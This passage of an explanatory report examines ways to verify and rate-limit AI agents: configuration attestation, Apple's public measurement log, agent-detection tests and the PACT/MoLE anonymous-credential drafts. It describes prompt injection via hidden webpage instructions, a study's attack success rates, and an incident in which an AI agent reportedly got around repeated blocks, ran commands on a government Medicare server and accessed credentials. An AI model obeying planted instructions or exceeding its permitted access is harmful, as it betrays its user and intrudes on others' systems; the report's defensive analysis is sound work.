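Changing one comma in the system prompt changes the measurement, so the operator would need to publish a new reference value after every edit. If the operator rents its model from another company, the container holds only the model's name and an address to call, so the measurement covers the program around the model but not the model itself.

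Even a complete measurement covers only part of what determines the agent's next action:

action = agent(program, weights, system prompt, user's request, web pages, tool results).

The last three arrive after the measurement. A resale site could hide an instruction in its page for visiting agents to buy ten seats. If the woman's agent obeyed, *r* would stay the same. The chip could hash these inputs too, but the ticket seller can't judge a page or a request from its hash. The seller would need the text itself, including whatever the woman had told her agent in private.

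In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much such checks help by simulating eight organisations whose agents ran university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They tried 14 attacks on two of the organisations, running each attack three times in each of five wordings on each of five models. They then added signatures, certificates, a check of the agent's configuration, and limits on what the agent could do, one at a time. The configuration check compared the model, a tool and a hash of the system prompt with their approved versions.

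| Attack | Stopped before adding the configuration check | Stopped after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Alter the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hide instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Together, the defences raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. The perfect scores are unsurprising because the check only has to detect that two values differ. The last row matters more for a shopping agent. There, the approved model read the hidden instructions while using its approved prompt, so the check found nothing wrong. The outcome depended on the model. The attack always succeeded against two of the five models and failed 93% of the time against another. The five included older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may resist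 more often, but that improvement would come from the models rather than the configuration check.

Limits on actions helped with attacks that the configuration check couldn't stop. One rule prevented an agent from changing records at another organisation's request, and it raised the success rate against that attack from 16% to 71%. The ticket seller can likewise enforce its limit at the checkout, whichever agent places the order.

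The experiment didn't include hardware. The host reported its own configuration, and Nguyen and Husain accept that a compromised host could report a false one. In the simulation, organisations also checked their own agents, whereas the ticket seller would be checking somebody else's. The accompanying software package lets an organisation check an outside agent, but the published results don't come from that package. The package also leaves the agent's own organisation to decide which configuration is approved, so a broker could approve a prompt that told its agent to buy every seat in the hall, and the agent would pass the check.

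### Apple's public measurements

A seller could avoid relying on the operator's word if outsiders could examine each approved version. Apple has built such a system for Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It records the measurement of every production release in a public, append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.

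Before an iPhone sends a request, it obtains attestations from the servers that might process it. It checks that the attestations come from genuine Apple hardware and that their measurements appear in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. If Apple installed an altered version of the software without logging it, iPhones would not send requests to the servers running it, and if Apple did log it, researchers could find it.

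The log and the attestation depend on each other. Apple could secretly approve a harmful version if there were no log, and its servers could run something other than the good software listed in the log if there were no attestation. Certificate Transparency depends on browsers' checks in a similar way.

An agent operator could copy this design. A consumer group might test version 14 of a shopping agent, and the ticket seller could then accept only version 14. As long as the hardware was sound, the operator couldn't submit a careful agent for testing and then run a reckless one.

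This would have limits. Apple makes the chips, runs the servers, keeps the log and writes the iPhone software that checks it, so users still depend heavily on one company. It also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release's software, and people may already be using the release before then. The larger difficulty for agents is that Apple mainly promises privacy. Researchers can read code to see whether a server stores or leaks requests, but they can't read a model's weights to see whether it will always keep to the woman's budget. If the operator published only a hash of the weights, outsiders would know when the model had changed but not how.

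### Testing whether a model is there at all

A website can look for a much weaker fact without hardware attestation, namely that some language model is taking part. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes such a test for services that welcome agents but don't want simple scripts to flood them with junk. The test reverses the usual puzzle for keeping out bots, because software with a language model should pass and simpler software should fail.

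The website generates a set of fictional facts, writes them into a report of several hundred words and asks the visitor a question about it. The website can calculate the answer directly from the facts, while the visitor has to understand the text. Eight models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%. Two scripts that searched for keywords and simple patterns scored 21% and 4% on the same material. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies bill for) per question. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each answer costs about 0.16 cents. A million junk submissions would then cost $1,647 if each needed its own answer, which might deter a spammer but would be too little to matter to a ticket broker.

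Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour. They collected 720 visits to a mock shop from twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers trained on two shopping tasks averaged 95.8% accuracy on a third. All four recognised every human visit in the test, and they only confused bots and agents with each other. But the same agent programs appeared in training and testing, so the study didn't test how well the method recognises unfamiliar ones.

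As Xu and Li point out, a visitor can use a model to pass the test and then switch to a script. More frequent tests would make this more expensive, but would also slow down honest agents. Passing also doesn't identify the model or the person it works for, and a scalper's agent would pass as easily as the woman's.

### The Medicare portal

Knowing who operates an agent guarantees little about its conduct, as an incident in Australia shows. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June 2026, it then retrieved both public and non-public data from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

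OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the government agency responsible for the website. Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon.

People disagree about how serious the breach was. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) reported that archived code from the website directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to hack anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said that the agent got around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. According to OpenAI's email, as quoted by Information Age, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of the server's internal program files and created a test file on it. This supports the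 more serious account, because those actions go well beyond following a link.

Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reports that the agent accessed credentials of some kind.

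If the agent had signed its requests and run on attested hardware, its signatures would have verified under OpenAI's name, and its measurements would have matched what OpenAI intended to run. The instruction to research medical spending was also harmless. A website that accepted only publicly tested versions could have rejected the agent for lacking the usual safeguards, but a site that offers statistics to the public has little reason to be so strict.

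Signed requests would have helped more after the breach. With OpenAI's name in the website's own logs, the agency could have contacted the company as soon as it noticed the strange requests, instead of waiting 83 days for OpenAI's email.

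## Anonymous credentials from many vouching parties

Even if the ticket seller knows who operates an agent, it has to enforce its limit for each customer. It could make everyone log in with a verified phone number, but that would reduce their privacy. Several browser makers are working on an alternative. A company that already knows the woman would vouch for her, and the seller could limit what she or her agent does without learning who she is.

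The project is called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Dennis Jackson, a cryptographer at Mozilla, proposed it in December 2025 to an anti-fraud group at the web standards body W3C, according to the group's digest (W3C, 2025). On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Two weeks later, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published a technical design as IETF drafts under another name, MoLE. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) describe the whole system in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, and their companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), covers the cryptography.

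### Limits need something scarce

Mozilla argues that a website troubled by bots only needs to know that each visitor is staying under a limit, not who the visitor is. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, or a scalper who reaches it can start again with a new identity. Apple's Private Access Tokens tie it to a device. PACT would accept anything that honest people already have and an attacker can't cheaply get in bulk, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing.

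Mozilla's example is a VPN, which hides its customers' IP addresses by sending their traffic through shared ones. Websites often block all VPN users. If the VPN company vouched for its subscribers, a website could set a separate limit for each one.

Privacy Pass, developed in 2018, used anonymous tokens to spare users of the Tor privacy network some of Cloudflare's puzzles, and the search engine Kagi now uses it for private searches. These systems work partly because a few parties agree in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them. PACT's developers want any website to be able to issue tokens.

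### From the VPN company to the ticket seller

In this system, an Anchor is a party that vouches for people. Suppose the woman subscribes to a VPN, her agent runs in her browser, and the ticket seller wants to limit how often each visitor searches for seats.

1. The VPN company, acting as an Anchor, gives her browser an Anchor's endorsement. This is a token that the company signs without seeing it.
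2. Her agent later visits tickets.example. The browser exchanges the Anchor's endorsement for a credential from the seller's Moderator, the party that sets and enforces the limit. The seller can be its own Moderator or share one with other websites.
3. Each time the agent searches, the browser presents the credential, which contains a balance that the Moderator can't see. The Moderator learns whether the balance is high enough and sends back a new credential with an adjusted balance.

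| Step | What the Anchor learns | What the Moderator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The Anchor endorses the client | Which customer it is vouching for | Nothing |
| The client exchanges the Anchor's endorsement for a credential | Nothing | That one of the Anchors it accepts has vouched for this client, and that nobody has used this Anchor's endorsement here before |
| The client presents the credential | Nothing | Whether the balance passes the check |

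The Moderator doesn't learn which Anchor vouched for the woman, because that would reveal where she is a customer. Schlesinger and colleagues intend these protections to hold even if Anchors and Moderators pool their records, whereas Apple's tokens protect privacy only if the attester and the issuer don't collude.

The website can still see the visitor's IP address and her browser's characteristics. It also learns her name if she pays by card, so a ticket seller's customers would benefit mainly before they buy.

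### Hiding the Anchor

*MoLE Protocols* offers two ways to hide the Anchor. In the one designed specially for MoLE, the browser picks a random number *k* and the Anchor signs it blindly, so the Anchor can't recognise *k* later. To get a credential, the browser reveals *k* and proves that it holds a signature *s* for which at least one of these checks succeeds:

Verify(first Anchor's public key, *k*, *s*)

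Verify(second Anchor's public key, *k*, *s*)

and so on, through all the Anchors that the Moderator accepts. The proof reveals neither *s* nor which check succeeded. The Moderator records *k* and refuses it if it appears again, so nobody can get a second credential from the same Anchor's endorsement.

If a Moderator accepts only one Anchor, the proof reveals which Anchor endorsed the browser. A dishonest Moderator could also find this out by showing different lists of Anchors to different people. If it accepted 16 Anchors, it could ask a browser for an endorsement from one half of the list, then from half of the remaining candidates, and identify the Anchor after four answers. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browser makers to ensure that everyone receives the same list. One way is to publish the lists where outsiders can compare them, much as Certificate Transparency does for certificates.

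### A small rate limit

Suppose the seller starts every credential with a balance of 3. Each search subtracts 1, and each purchase adds 4 because it suggests a real customer.

| What the agent does | Moderator's check | Answer | Adjustment | Hidden balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a credential | None | None | None | 3 |
| Searches for seats | At least 1? | Yes | −1 | 2 |
| Searches again | At least 1? | Yes | −1 | 1 |
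| Buys one seat | At least 1? | Yes | +4 | 5 |

The Moderator receives three yes answers, and the credentials don't reveal that all three came from the same customer. A script that only searches would use up its balance in three searches and fail the check on the fourth. It couldn't go back to an earlier credential with a higher balance, because each one works only once. The Moderator can also cut a client off immediately by not sending a new credential, as the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains. Of MoLE's three proposed credential schemes, only ACT (Anonymous Credit Tokens) has all the properties the designers want, and they haven't yet settled exactly how it would carry out the check and the adjustment.

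Enough yes-or-no answers can identify a client. A dishonest Moderator could give every client a different starting balance, then keep subtracting 1 and checking whether anything was left. The number of checks before the balance ran out would identify the client. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browsers to limit how many checks they answer during a visit.

Some people will have several Anchor's endorsements. If each credential allows *X* requests before the Moderator cuts it off, and an abuser has *E* Anchor's endorsements, the abuser gets

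*X* × *E*

requests in total. A script with 75 of them could make 225 searches.

The same arithmetic applies if the seller enforces its six-seat limit with the hidden balance, starting each credential at 6 and subtracting 1 for every seat. A broker with 75 vouched-for accounts could still buy 450 seats. A fan with a VPN, a newspaper subscription and a phone contract could get three credentials and buy 18. Lowering the starting balance to 2 would limit this fan to six seats, but a fan with only one Anchor could then buy just two. Schlesinger and colleagues advise Moderators to choose Anchors that together cover most honest users but give each person few endorsements. These aims conflict because each added Anchor gives some people a first endorsement and others a second.

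### Whose credential does an agent use?

An agent in the woman's browser can present her credentials. If the agent misbehaves, her balance falls, so she has a reason to choose a careful one. The seller can't tell from the credential whether she or the agent is searching. According to Google's Sam Schlesinger, participants at a workshop in London in May 2026 agreed that browser agents count as user agents, meaning software that acts for a person as a browser does (Schlesinger, 2026).

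The operator of an agent could instead run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents. This would suit agents that run on the operator's servers and don't have access to the credentials in the woman's browser. The seller would then have to rely on the operator to limit how many endorsements each customer gets.

Cloudflare's announcement describes PACT differently, saying a browser could use the tokens to prove "that a human is in the loop". The MoLE drafts don't support such a strong claim, because a credential works the same way whether a person or an agent is in control. An Anchor may also vouch for anyone who solves a puzzle, and Mozilla says bots now solve such puzzles faster than people do.

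### Anonymous credentials for bots

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply the same idea to crawlers and other bots. Rescorla had already argued at the IETF for protecting websites from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. The first version of the proposal, from April, predates the MoLE drafts. The July version adopts MoLE's terms and suggests using its cryptography.

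A bot's operator would register with an Anchor, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. Rescorla and Barnes compare independent Anchors to the web PKI's certificate authorities (CAs), a small number of which serve millions of websites. Each Anchor would publish its policy, and websites would choose which policies to accept. Several Anchors could follow the same policy, as CAs follow the Baseline Requirements.

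Anchors differ from CAs in what the relying party learns. A CA's certificate names the website it vouches for, while a site that checks one of these bots normally learns which Anchor vouched for it but not which bot it is. Rescorla and Barnes would let Anchors with equivalent policies hide which of them vouched for the bot, but they don't require it.

A crawler may visit thousands of sites, so it would be inconvenient for it to need a new Anchor's endorsement for each one. Rescorla and Barnes want a bot to be able to reuse one anywhere, but only once per Moderator in a given period. To allow this, the bot shows each Moderator a number calculated in roughly this way:

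number = H(bot's secret ∥ Moderator's domain ∥ period).

If the bot asks the same Moderator for a second credential in the same period, the number repeats and the Moderator refuses. Another Moderator sees an unrelated number, so the two Moderators can't use the numbers to link the bot's visits. The bot must also prove that it calculated the number correctly from a secret tied to its Anchor's endorsement. Rescorla and Barnes note that the corresponding number in MoLE doesn't seem to include the Moderator's identity, which might prevent this kind of reuse.

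| What a website can do | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests from each bot | Lists of particular bots to allow or deny |
| Set different limits for different Anchors, if it can see which Anchor vouched | A higher starting limit for one bot than for others with the same Anchor |
| Require a condition, such as being a non-profit or paying for access | Auditing what a particular bot has done |

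Rescorla and Barnes gave up these abilities deliberately, to make it harder for websites to discriminate against individual bots. This would benefit the consumer magazine's price-checking bot that Daniel Gillmor described at the Montréal meeting, because a shop couldn't use the credential to block that bot alone. The shop could still show a different price to authenticated bots as a group.

The ticket seller would probably miss these abilities more. Rescorla and Barnes accept that if registration is cheap, one bot can obtain several credentials. At $100 each, a broker's 75 registrations would cost $7,500. That is about $17 for each of 450 seats at one concert, and less per seat if the broker reused the registrations.

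Anonymity would also have made the breach of Australia's Medicare portal harder to investigate. If OpenAI's agent had used one of these credentials, the government agency could have learned at most which Anchor had vouched for it, and the Anchor couldn't have identified which customer made the requests.

### No common root program

Under PACT, each website chooses one Moderator, and each Moderator chooses which Anchors to accept. No central body takes applications, requires audits or holds public discussions. A new Anchor can start once one Moderator accepts it, whereas a new CA normally has to satisfy all four major root programs.

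Browser makers would still have some power. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that a browser could refuse to use an Anchor's endorsements until enough people hold them, because someone in a very small group is easy to identify. They don't specify how many people are enough, so the browser maker would decide. If a local library began vouching for its 200 members, its tokens might not work at first.

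Websites also have a reason to share a large Moderator. If 100 ticket sites each ran their own and allowed three searches per credential, a scalper with one credential for each site could make 300 searches. With a shared Moderator and a single limit, one credential would allow only three searches across all the sites. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that scale benefits Moderators, and Mozilla compares the risk of concentration to today's concentration among companies that protect websites. Cloudflare would be an obvious candidate to run a large Moderator. Mozilla responds that each site could still switch to another one.

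### Finding a bad Anchor

A Moderator can drop an Anchor at any time, but it may not know which one to drop. A false certificate names the CA that issued it, which is how an outsider could trace the certificates for 1.1.1.1 to Fina. A MoLE credential doesn't reveal which Anchor was behind it. Suppose a Moderator accepts three Anchors, with these invented results:

| Anchor | Credentials issued | Used abusively | Share |
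|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| B | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| C | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All three | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |

The Moderator sees only the last row. Anchor C may be selling its tokens to scalpers, or a thief may have copied its private key, which would let the thief make unlimited tokens. The Moderator could drop each Anchor in turn and see whether abuse fell, but each test would inconvenience that Anchor's honest customers.

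Mozilla acknowledges that Moderators without better information would probably choose Anchors conservatively, which could create new gatekeepers. The starting balance gives Moderators another reason to be conservative. A Moderator can't give a higher balance to customers of a careful Anchor without revealing which Anchor they used, so it has to set everyone's balance according to the weakest Anchor on its list. If it dropped small or unfamiliar Anchors and kept a few large banks and technology companies, it could give the remaining users a higher balance.

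Rescorla and Barnes avoid much of this problem by normally showing a website which Anchor vouched for a bot. The website can then trace abuse to that Anchor and give its bots a lower limit. But they also want bots to need only a few registrations, which is easiest if there are few Anchors.

### Counting abuse in private

Mozilla proposes to measure how much abuse comes through each Anchor without revealing which Anchor any individual used. It points to Prio, a system that splits each report between servers run by different organisations.

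Suppose an abusive client got its credential through Anchor C. Its report is (0, 0, 1), with one position for each Anchor. The client's software splits the report into two random-looking lists that add up to it if you keep only the last digit of each sum:

(7, 4, 2) + (3, 6, 9) = (0, 0, 1).

One server receives the first list and the other receives the second, and neither list reveals anything by itself. Each server adds up the lists for all the abusive clients. When the servers combine their totals, the result is (6, 3, 60), and the Moderator knows that it should drop Anchor C. (A real system uses much larger numbers, so that totals like 60 don't lose their first digit.)

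This part of the system would depend on the servers not colluding, an assumption that the rest of PACT was designed to avoid. A scalper's software could also falsely report Anchor A, unless the system ties each report to the Anchor endorsement that the client actually used. Schlesinger and colleagues haven't explained how they would do this. They count Anchor feedback among their protections against centralisation, but the section on it in their draft contains only a note to write it.

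### The fear of an oligopoly

A post on the security blog rud.is attacked PACT the day after Cloudflare's announcement. It accepted that the cryptography was sound but objected that nobody had settled who could issue tokens. It predicted that a few large companies would decide who counts as legitimate, with no appeal for the people they refuse. It also called PACT a new version of Web Environment Integrity, which Google dropped in 2023.

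Its best argument describes what it calls a ratchet. At first, a token only lets people skip a puzzle. As more people get tokens, not having one becomes more suspicious, and each website gradually treats visitors without tokens more harshly. Take 1,000 visits, 900 from people and 100 from bots without tokens:

| People who have tokens | Visits without a token | Share of those visits from bots |
|---|---|---|
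| 20% | 720 people and 100 bots | 12% |
| 95% | 45 people and 100 bots | 69% |

A website that turned away visitors without tokens would lose 720 people in the first case but only 45 in the second. Tokens could become compulsory without anyone deciding they should be. rud.is lists some groups that might suffer, including security researchers who scan the internet, archives, and people with old hardware or unusual browsers.

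The blog also predicts that people will sell tokens. It argues that issuers would then have to count the tokens each client gets, and that the obvious way is to tie the count to a device, which would bring back hardware attestation.

PACT's developers don't seem to have replied to rud.is directly, but Mozilla's account and the July drafts answer some of its points. Any website could become an Anchor and could count tokens per account instead of per device. Visitors with no Anchor could still solve a puzzle or create an account, as they do now. *MoLE Protocols* also recommends that browsers randomly ignore some requests for optional credentials, so that websites keep serving people without credentials. Google considered a similar holdback for Web Environment Integrity. The draft doesn't suggest how often browsers should ignore requests, and doing so wouldn't help at a website that insists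 on a credential.

The comparison with Web Environment Integrity seems too harsh, because PACT doesn't require a device maker's approval. But the drafts would let a Moderator accept only Anchors that check devices. rud.is also wants accreditation and appeals for issuers, and a guarantee that websites will never penalise visitors without tokens, but the drafts include none of these. A small Anchor that every large Moderator refused would be in much the same position as an agent missing from every admission list.

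### Unfinished drafts and an absent Apple

The MoLE drafts are individual proposals. The architecture draft dates from 6 July 2026 and is due to expire on 7 January 2027. The proceedings of the IETF's July meeting in Vienna list updates on MoLE and Privacy Pass (IETF, 2026). The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE, but not a working group.

Anonymous Bot Authentication is also an individual draft, due to expire on 20 January 2027. Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has had little security analysis. The Web Bot Auth working group scheduled 40 minutes for it in Vienna, the same as for the named-signature draft that the group later adopted (IETF, 2026).

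Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have committed to developing PACT and submitting it for standardisation, but Cloudflare's announcement gives no date for it to appear in their browsers. At the end of July, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported that websites couldn't use it, and no browser maker appears to have launched it since.

Apple isn't among the partners that Cloudflare named, and it doesn't seem to have taken a public position on PACT. It already has a working system, Private Access Tokens, so it has less need for a new one. Most iPhone browsers have to use Apple's browser engine, so Chrome and Firefox probably couldn't offer PACT there without Apple's help. Without that help, a ticket seller that adopted PACT would still need another way to check many of the fans who shop on their phones.
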